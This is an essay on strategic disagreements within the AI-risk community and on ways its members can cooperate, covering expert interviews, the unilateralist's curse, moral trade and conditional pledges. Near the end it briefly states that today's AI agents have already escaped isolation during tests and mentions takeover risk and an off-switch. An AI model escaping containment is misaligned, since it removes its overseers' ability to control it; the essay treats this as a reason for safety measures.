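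| The first human-level AI will resemble the language models of 2023 | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could well take over | 7 | 2 |
| Passing regulation is an important way to prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Studying the inner workings of models is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| AI will improve extremely fast once it can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Society should slow AI development | 3 | 1 |

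The numbers don't add up to 17 because McLean counted only people who raised a subject, and his questions changed as he went along. The numbers can show that people disagreed, but not how the field as a whole divided.

The experts named many mistakes, and some of their criticisms conflicted. Nine thought the field relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. Four said some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views, while David Krueger thought researchers were too timid about saying that AI might take over. Worry about AI risk had helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but five experts thought it was probably bad that these companies existed.

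McLean chose interviewees partly for their differing opinions, so he was likely to find disagreement. He approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, and many of those he did interview criticised MIRI. The interviews record what people thought when GPT-4 was the best model available. Field's 2025 survey is newer, but it included too few safety researchers to show whether these divisions have narrowed. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article on the news site Transformer, still relied on McLean's interviews to discuss the movement's mistakes.

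### What the divisions have cost

People blame the divisions for confusing officials, wasting effort and spreading distrust. There is good evidence that the divisions exist, but much less that they have caused these harms.

Tegmark says most people, including top decision-makers, don't know that the two camps exist, and often ask him whether he wants to speed AI up or slow it down. Members of the field have also argued against one another's proposals. Evan Hubinger told McLean that the company Conjecture opposed sensible measures because they did not go far enough, such as responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. But neither Tegmark nor Hubinger names an official who rejected a measure because the advice conflicted. The best evidence that unity helps is indirect. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes speaks to policymakers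 said that joint letters give them cover to act on a subject they know they don't understand.

Some efforts clearly work against each other. One of McLean's experts, Nora Belrose, wanted to speed up the development of open-source AI so that a rich elite could not keep the technology to itself. Another feared above all that people would misuse open-source models to cause a catastrophe. If Belrose succeeds, she will make the other expert's task harder.

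The forum post *Hot take*, written around 2024, accuses the movement more broadly of being "way too sectarian". It argues that cautious people keep leaving OpenAI on principle, some to found Anthropic and others to start groups such as METR, and so give up influence over the companies with the most computing power. It predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance and that METR would have little or no effect on catastrophic risks. Anthropic has instead become one of the leading companies. A DeepMind employee replied at the time that METR had influenced him, and in 2026 METR's staff examined both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. The people who left did not become irrelevant, though their departures may have increased the total risk, since another strong competitor can speed up the race.

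Distrust of people who work at the companies is easier to document. Three of McLean's experts thought the field was too close to the companies. Employees may want their own company to win, and their contracts can limit what they say about it, in some cases for life. The quarrel continued after the employees' letter. In late November 2026, critics accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", or planning to hand power over to AI, and Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz says in *AI #196* that the company has no plan at all.

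Fear of employers is harder to measure. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it launched and found that 267 of the 1,134, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, and others may only have wanted to avoid publicity. The reader who appeared to work at OpenAI urged colleagues who agreed with the 2025 statement to sign it, and knew of nobody there who had suffered for supporting SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety.

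Some of the distrust is sensible. Outsiders should discount an employee's praise of the company that pays her, as they would a drug company's praise of its own drug. But distrust does harm when it leads people to ignore good evidence from inside a company, or makes employees stop sharing it. For example, Anthropic's account of attacks by its agents is useful even to people who want to shut Anthropic down.

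### The quarrel over present harms

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The letter also made public a quarrel between the AI-risk community and researchers in AI ethics, who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) sets out the complaints on both sides.

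Ethics researchers complain that people who worry about extinction belittle their work, attract the money and attention that it needs, and help AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. Some ethics researchers have lost their jobs for raising concerns about existing systems. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without good arguments and mock anyone who takes it seriously. Some critics have traced the concern to racism or eugenics.

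People on both sides do hold these grievances, but some of the claims behind them are hard to check. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* withholds some of its references to protect individuals, and notes that safety researchers dispute the claim about money. The two groups' main substantive disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. They agree on much else, including that technology companies usually don't take responsibility for AI seriously enough. Adam Gleave, another of McLean's experts, pointed out that both want independent audits and safety tests that a system must pass before release. When the groups treat each other as rivals, measures that both want may get less support than they could.

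Some campaigners have since found allies outside the field. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian groups.

Others doubt that such alliances will help to prevent extinction. Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator quoted in Transformer, fears that a popular movement would drop existential risk in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres. He also thinks a badly run movement could damage experts' credibility, which he considers one of the field's main strengths. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass some law on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in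 every demographic group. This supports McCoy, because such an unpopular cause needs allies, but also Leicht, because allies with other priorities could easily drop it.

### Why a community needs some disagreement

Disagreement also helps people find mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of its survey questions and corrected its paper after outside critics noticed. Safety research has also moved in a direction critics wanted. McLean's experts directed most of their complaints about theory at older work, and were more positive about the current amount of experimental work. Hubinger defended the theorists, noting that a few years earlier there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Better models may therefore explain the change just as well as the criticism does.

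The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a more general argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He showed that a group of researchers can do better if some of them work on a method that is probably wrong. Suppose that nine researchers have two methods to choose from. There is a 60% chance that the first is the right one, a 30% chance that the second is, and a 10% chance that neither is. Each researcher who uses the right method has an even chance of finding the answer. If all nine choose the first method, the group succeeds with a probability of about 60%. If five choose the first and four the second, the probability is

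0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 86%.

Researchers who each want to use the most promising method will all choose the first. Kitcher concluded that ambition can produce a better division. If the researchers using the successful method are all equally likely to win a prize for it, the first method becomes less attractive as more of them choose it. In this invented example, six researchers settle on the first method and three on the second, with an 85% chance of success. Honest disagreement about which method is better can spread them out in the same way.

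This gives the AI-risk community a reason to be glad that some of its members work on alignment and others on a treaty. But Kitcher's two methods don't interfere with each other, whereas a careful company may speed up the race that campaigners want to stop. Ambitious people also may not divide themselves well between the approaches. Companies can offer much higher pay and far more computing power than campaign groups, which may draw too many people to the same approach.

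Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how much researchers should talk to one another. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated researchers who choose between an old method, which they know works half the time, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round they use the method they currently prefer, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of their contacts. They learn nothing about the new method by using the old one, so if everyone abandons the new method, nobody will discover whether it is better.

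For example, suppose the new method works 60% of the time, but the researchers think it might work only 40% of the time. Each sees a 60% chance that the higher figure is right. One researcher tries the method ten times, and it works four times. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the higher figure is right falls to 40%, so anyone who learns of the result prefers the old method. A result this bad or worse happens about one time in six. If everybody hears of it before running a trial, they all give up the better method for good. If only two colleagues hear of it, the others carry on, and their results may later change those two colleagues' minds.

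In Zollman's simulations, groups of researchers who were all in contact with each other agreed sooner than groups in which each researcher was in contact with only two others, but they settled on the worse method more often. He later suggested research on stomach ulcers as a possible real example. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was correct, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did not revive it until the 1980s.

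Other researchers have found that Zollman's result depends heavily on his assumptions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model with many settings and found the effect mainly when learning was difficult, because there were few researchers, their experiments were small, or the two methods were almost equally good. The calculation above suggests why. If ten researchers each run ten trials at once and pool the results, the chance that the first round misleads them falls from one in six to under 2%. Frey and Šešelja (2020) changed several of Zollman's simplifications and concluded that the effect of close contact varies greatly with the circumstances.

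The AI-risk community arguably fits the difficult case, since it is small and its evidence about superintelligence is weak. Four of McLean's experts thought that too many people in it adopt the views of a few leading thinkers, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which is how a mistake would spread. But Zollman's loosely connected groups are right more often partly because they take longer to agree, and people who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 think there is too little time for that.

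## How people who disagree about strategy can cooperate

People can cooperate without agreeing about strategy. They can work on projects they all want, refrain from acts most of them think dangerous, exchange concessions, or promise to act if enough others do. This matters because those who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 can't wait for the whole AI-risk community to agree, and weeks of structured debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters hardly changed anyone's estimate.

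### Work that helps on many views

Benjamin Todd's list of 11 priorities, *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), includes measures that people with many different views could expect to help, or at least do little harm. He leaves out an indefinite pause, a race against China, a single "Manhattan project" and the open release of every model, because supporting any of these means taking a side. Among the remaining measures, he prefers those that few people work on relative to how much they could achieve, especially in the most dangerous scenarios.

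Todd wants faster research on alignment and control, outside testing of new models, agreed red lines backed by an off-switch, and preparations for an international slowdown. He also wants a balance of power in which nobody can dominate, better security at AI companies, defences against engineered pandemics, and early work on questions such as how to treat digital minds. The remaining items on his list are to use AI for all this work, train more people to do it, and improve the list.

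Todd is unsure whether an indefinite pause is feasible or desirable, but thinks a slowdown that added one year just as AI began to accelerate its own development could reduce the risk significantly. Either would require a way to verify that China and the United States were complying. People who disagree about whether a pause should last a year or decades can therefore work together on verification.

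Supporters of the other measures can also have quite different reasons:

| Measure | Someone who wants a halt | Someone who wants careful building | Someone who thinks an AI takeover very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models | Tests could show that a halt is urgent | Companies could fix faults before release | Customers would get more reliable products |
| Better security at AI companies | Thieves couldn't carry on forbidden work elsewhere | Careful companies would keep their lead | Criminals couldn't steal hacking tools |
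| Monitoring wastewater for unknown viruses | AI could help somebody design a virus | AI could help somebody design a virus | Pandemics are dangerous even without AI |
| An off-switch | A long halt needs one | A short pause needs one | It could stop an AI that was attacking computers |

The last entry is the least certain, because a sceptic may be more afraid of a government that can turn off other people's computers than of a runaway AI.

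Todd based the list on points of agreement among the people he most respects in the field, who are only some of those with an informed opinion. People who want powerful models to be open to all would dislike his plan to lock them down. Some people who fear AI criticize even alignment research, because it may give companies an excuse to race. Todd concedes that every item has drawbacks and could easily make things worse.

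His method can also reject the best plan. Suppose a funder thinks two views are equally likely to be right. Plan X is worth 2 units on both views, while plan Y is worth 20 on one and −4 on the other. Y is worth 8 on average, but a rule against plans that do harm on any view excludes it. The rule makes sense if people who hold the second view would spend their time and money fighting Y. If they wouldn't, the funder gives up an average of 6 units just to avoid disagreement.

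### Restraint in acts that nobody can undo

Cooperation also requires people to refrain from some actions they could take alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier, but Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model, the numbers that make it work, is similar because one developer can do it and nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

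Suppose that an act would be harmful, that *N* people are each able to do it, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently and each follows her own judgement, the probability that somebody does it is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five people and 88% for twenty. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased. The risk grows with the size of the group because the act happens even if only the most optimistic person misjudges it. AI companies' commercial motives make the problem worse.

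Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act should first share their evidence and reasoning, then let a majority decide if they still disagree. A vote reduces the risk that the harmful act goes ahead from 41% to about 0.9%, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, reduces it to 10%. But a vote helps much less if everyone has relied on the same misleading test.

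People who can't hold a vote can imagine one and act only if they think they would win it. They can also demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the act looks at all beneficial. If any of four people could act, each should go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the formula assumes people follow their own judgement naively. A more careful person would notice that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, which probably means the others think the act is bad. But if everyone holds back for this reason, she learns nothing from their inaction and should go back to trusting her own judgement. The stable solution is for people who favour the act to do it only some of the time.

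In the post's example, 15 people are each deciding whether to publish a paper that may be dangerous, and each judges it correctly 75% of the time. If anyone who favours publishing the paper publishes it with a probability of about 15%, a harmful paper comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all follow their own judgement. However, a good paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time, so talking to one another helps far more than clever reasoning alone.

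It matters who gets to vote. A vote limited to the companies able to build the most powerful AI would exclude everyone who chose not to start such a company because they thought it too dangerous. It would also exclude the public, who would bear most of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems in general terms but do not resolve them.

Deference can also block good acts. If any one of twenty people can veto a beneficial act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, somebody will veto it 88% of the time. A community would make as many mistakes by letting every member block a project as by letting every member start one. Treaties that every signatory must ratify and joint statements that every organisation must approve carry this risk.

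*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have often done great good, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. People already face strong pressure to conform, so a new rule in favour of conformity could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle. The principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that counting the views of outsiders, such as the American public, might have justified the leak.

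An employee who discovers that an AI company is hiding a dangerous result is in much the same position as Ellsberg. If she consults only her colleagues, she may stay silent when she should speak. The case for deferring to others is much stronger when deciding whether to release a dangerous model than when deciding whether to voice an opinion, because other people can answer an opinion. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for deference is "comply in action, defy in thought". Members of the community still have to form their own views, because a vote corrects mistakes only when the voters don't all make the same ones.

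### Trading concessions

People who hold back under such a rule get nothing in return. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges in which both sides gain by their own standards. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about more, and each thinks the world is better for it.

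A group that wants a pause could make a similar bargain with a group that wants safety research. Say the campaigners are promoting a law that would let the government pause all work on the most advanced models. The researchers are lukewarm about a pause, and above all want to go on studying those models. They agree to support the law in public, and in return the campaigners accept an exemption for safety research. With invented values, the bargain looks like this:

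| | Value to the campaigners | Value to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers support the law | +10 | −2 |
| The campaigners accept the exemption | −3 | +8 |
| Both | +7 | +6 |

Neither group would make its concession without something in return, but both gain from the exchange. The campaigners accept the risk that a company might disguise ordinary development as safety research. The researchers may lose some goodwill at the companies, but they could use the time that a pause would give them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that the amount of time still matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment research.

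These two groups may share values and disagree only about the facts. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by different moral views, so their bargain might not count as moral trade. But he notes that different beliefs also give people reasons to trade, as they do on the stock market.

Opponents can also agree to stop spending money to offset each other's efforts. Suppose one donor plans to give $1 million to a campaign for a ban on superintelligence, and another plans to give $1 million to a campaign against the ban. Each thinks her own side spends money twice as effectively as the other side, so she values the two gifts together as much as $500,000 for her campaign alone. They could instead give the $2 million to pandemic defences. Both should agree to this if each thinks a dollar spent there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her own campaign.

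The main obstacle is trust. Ord distinguishes factual trust (that the other side is doing what it promised) from counterfactual trust (that it would not have done so anyway). The campaigners can see whether the researchers publicly support the law, but not what they tell officials in private. Regular checks help if both groups expect the arrangement to continue. Each group could also leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if caught cheating. If a group would save $100,000 by cheating and has a one in five chance of being caught, the deposit has to be more than $500,000.

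Counterfactual trust is harder, because people often don't know what they would have done themselves. If there is a probability *c* that the researchers would have supported the law anyway, the bargain is worth

10(1 − *c*) − 3

to the campaigners. They lose by it if *c* is above 70%. The donors have the same problem. The blogger jefftk, in *Counterfactual Trust*, observes that a gift to a compromise charity can free other donors to spend their money elsewhere. If one of the two was going to fund pandemic defences in any case, she can now use that money for her campaign. Ord thinks short agreements between people who know each other's character suffer least from this.

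Formal markets have had mixed success. In 2000 and 2004, American voters used websites to swap votes with people in other states, a practice that a federal appeals court later found legal. A site called Repledge was meant to match donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

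A market for concessions could also reward threats. A group might announce a campaign against safety research only to win concessions for dropping it. A bargain can also harm people who had no part in it, such as small developers who would have to obey the law without an exemption. Ord expects such harms to be outweighed if people of all views trade, but small groups of insiders will not represent all views. The leaders of these groups may also be unable to make their members keep a bargain.

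### Promising to act if others do

Sometimes people already want the same thing but don't want to be the first to say so. When Max Tegmark launched the 2025 statement against superintelligence, he invited employees of AI companies to tell him privately how many of their colleagues would have to sign for them to sign too (*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*).

Suppose ten employees would each sign only if enough others did. Two would sign if at least two others did, three if at least four others did, and five only if all nine others did. If they wait for names to appear in public, nobody signs. If they all tell Tegmark their conditions, he can see that ten signatures would satisfy everyone and publish all the names together. But if one of the last five demands ten others, that condition can't be met. The other four in that group then drop out too, and only five people sign.

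Employees can do some of this informally. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees circulated the *Pacing the Frontier* petition before it became public, so nobody had to sign it alone.

In a larger test that is still going on, people can pledge to march in Washington for a treaty on *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The organisers will hold the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small march can send the wrong message. By the end of May 2026 they had 1,056 pledges, about 1% of what they need, and MIRI was still asking for more in August.

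The page's designer, who writes as Raemon, argues in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that such promises require little of people, because signing takes 30 seconds and signers need do nothing more unless the march will be large. One reader objected that it was hard to commit to an unknown date, even with a month's notice. Another wanted to begin with 10,000 people in San Francisco, because protests in Moscow in 2011 had grown once people saw that it was safe to attend. Raemon replied that recruiting 10,000 people would take about as much work as recruiting 100,000, and would mean asking famous supporters for help twice.

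A high threshold ensures that the event will be impressive if it happens, but makes it likely that it won't happen. A public count that stays at 1% of the target may also make the cause look weaker than it is, since many sympathisers won't have heard of the pledge or can't travel.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes applying the method to researchers' own work. Those at the leading companies would promise to stop developing AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers at all the companies promised the same. They might stay away from work, or come in but do only safety research. A website would verify their employment and keep their names secret unless the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company.

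Those numbers could be useful even if nobody stopped work, because they would show how many researchers were willing to risk something to slow the race. But pledgers would have to trust whoever runs the website with information that could end their careers. If most pledges came from one careful company, a stoppage would mainly help its rivals. A threshold for each company would prevent that, but it would also let the least worried company block the whole plan.

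A conditional promise works for people who would gladly act with others but are afraid to act alone. It isn't enough for someone who would rather let everyone else stop and then take the lead, because that person must also face a penalty for cheating. AI companies face this harder version of the problem.

### Seeking less power

Cooperation with outsiders depends on whether they trust the AI safety community. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to act in ways that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, favour giving jobs and grants to people who share their worries, and try to stop others from releasing models.

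Ngo acknowledges that nobody can achieve much without some power, but he thinks the community seeks more of it than most advocacy groups do, because its members feel great urgency, judge actions by their results, and concentrate on elites. Outsiders can't easily tell good motives from bad ones, so they resist anyone who seems to be gathering power. Ngo sees this resistance in the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and in the movement for open-source AI. He expects the struggle over AI to become harsher as more people realise how valuable control of it is and join in, including some who are very good at winning such struggles.

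The community's dealings with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, show how a strategy that depends on powerful allies can fail suddenly. His money supported an early attempt to influence American policy. A commenter on Tegmark's post who was involved at the time blamed his downfall for most of the community's lack of practical political work between 2022 and 2024, though one person's recollection can't establish the cause.

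Ngo recommends work that informs the public or prevents anyone from controlling too much. Todd proposes an independent body that publishes its tests of new models, which would give everybody the same information. A private arrangement in which safety groups advise officials may achieve the same result faster, but gives outsiders more reason for suspicion. Ngo also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they are worried about AI today, because competent people will start to worry as the evidence grows. He warns people against believing that it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome. Someone who believes this will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and will seek still more control when they resist.

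A later reviewer on the same page judged Ngo's post not useful. The reviewer accepted its facts but argued that in the United States any prominent political issue now divides people by party, however modestly its advocates behave. Unless the country changed its voting system, campaigners would then have to choose between keeping AI safety obscure and letting it become partisan. This is a good reason not to expect Ngo's advice to prevent polarisation, but it doesn't refute his point about trust, since people can distrust a movement for reasons unrelated to party.

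Timing is a more serious problem for Ngo. Suppose the community can help appoint either a capable official who doubts the risk or a less capable one who takes it seriously. If dangerous AI is 15 years away, the capable official has plenty of time to learn. If it arrives in 2027, she may change her mind too late. The community would also give up influence while the AI companies, which he considers strongly power-seeking too, kept theirs. His evidence is a list of examples, with no measurement of how other movements behave, so it can't show how much influence the community should give up.

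### Criticising allies in public

Allies have to decide how openly to criticise one another. Those who favour a united front argue that some disagreements make no difference yet. For example, one commenter on Tegmark's post thought that people who want to stop the AI race were misguided to argue now about whether a halt should last five years or forever, since governments can lift any ban later.

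The case for open dissent is that a false alliance hides dangerous differences between plans. The reader who defended Tegmark's division into two camps thought survival might sometimes require shaming people, but accepted that this departs from the norms that help people find the truth.

That is a serious drawback, especially if the person doing the shaming is wrong. When the critic in the same discussion dismissed supporters of both strategies as "fake", another reader objected that if 12 of the 20 people in a picture are fake, the other eight are still real. A sincere researcher could answer a specific charge, such as that she had opposed a particular law or hidden a particular result, but she can't answer a charge against her whole group.

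This suggests a norm that both sides could accept. Critics should be as harsh as the evidence allows about what someone has done or what a plan would cause, but they should have much stronger evidence before calling someone dishonest. Allies can campaign together for one measure without promising to stay silent about other issues. For example, a company's critics can support its call for outside testing and still condemn its new model.

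*Pacing the Frontier* worked in roughly this way, since people signed the same request for different reasons. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said in a comment on the statement's website that he signed to show people that others also see a possible need for coordination. Dawn Song was concerned about AI agents that can exploit flaws in software, and Laura Weidinger about whether the technology will serve the public. According to Axios, Alex Zhao of OpenAI went much further than the statement and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed partly because they did not have to accept a single account of the danger.

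People with very different estimates of P(doom) can also support the same measure. If we value each life at $7 million, an American figure that is generous for the world as a whole, removing a hundredth of the risk to people alive today is worth about $670 billion on the sceptics' estimate and $112 trillion on the concerned group's. Both groups should support a measure that does this for $10 billion, but only the concerned group should support it at $10 trillion. They therefore need to settle their disagreement about probability only for very expensive measures, which may well include a long halt.

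Disagreement about when AGI will arrive matters less for a measure that is ready quickly and stays useful. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both want companies to isolate their models during tests, because today's agents have already escaped. They are more likely to disagree about a measure that takes ten years to work, or one that needs costly upkeep until AGI arrives.

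Campaigners can lose this advantage if they ask supporters to accept their reasons as well as their demand. The page for the march in Washington presents the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as something "we believe". One potential marcher agreed with the general aim but thought the claim had a less than 50% chance of being true, and also thought the United States could reduce the risk considerably by slowing down alone. Raemon agreed that the organisers should present the claim as their own belief and add that people might support the march for other reasons.

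Raemon had also suggested "Build an Off Switch" to MIRI as an alternative slogan. It would probably attract more people than a call for a ban. But if the campaign succeeded, its supporters would have to decide when to use the switch, and someone who puts the risk at 1% would probably want to wait for much stronger evidence than someone who puts it at 90%.
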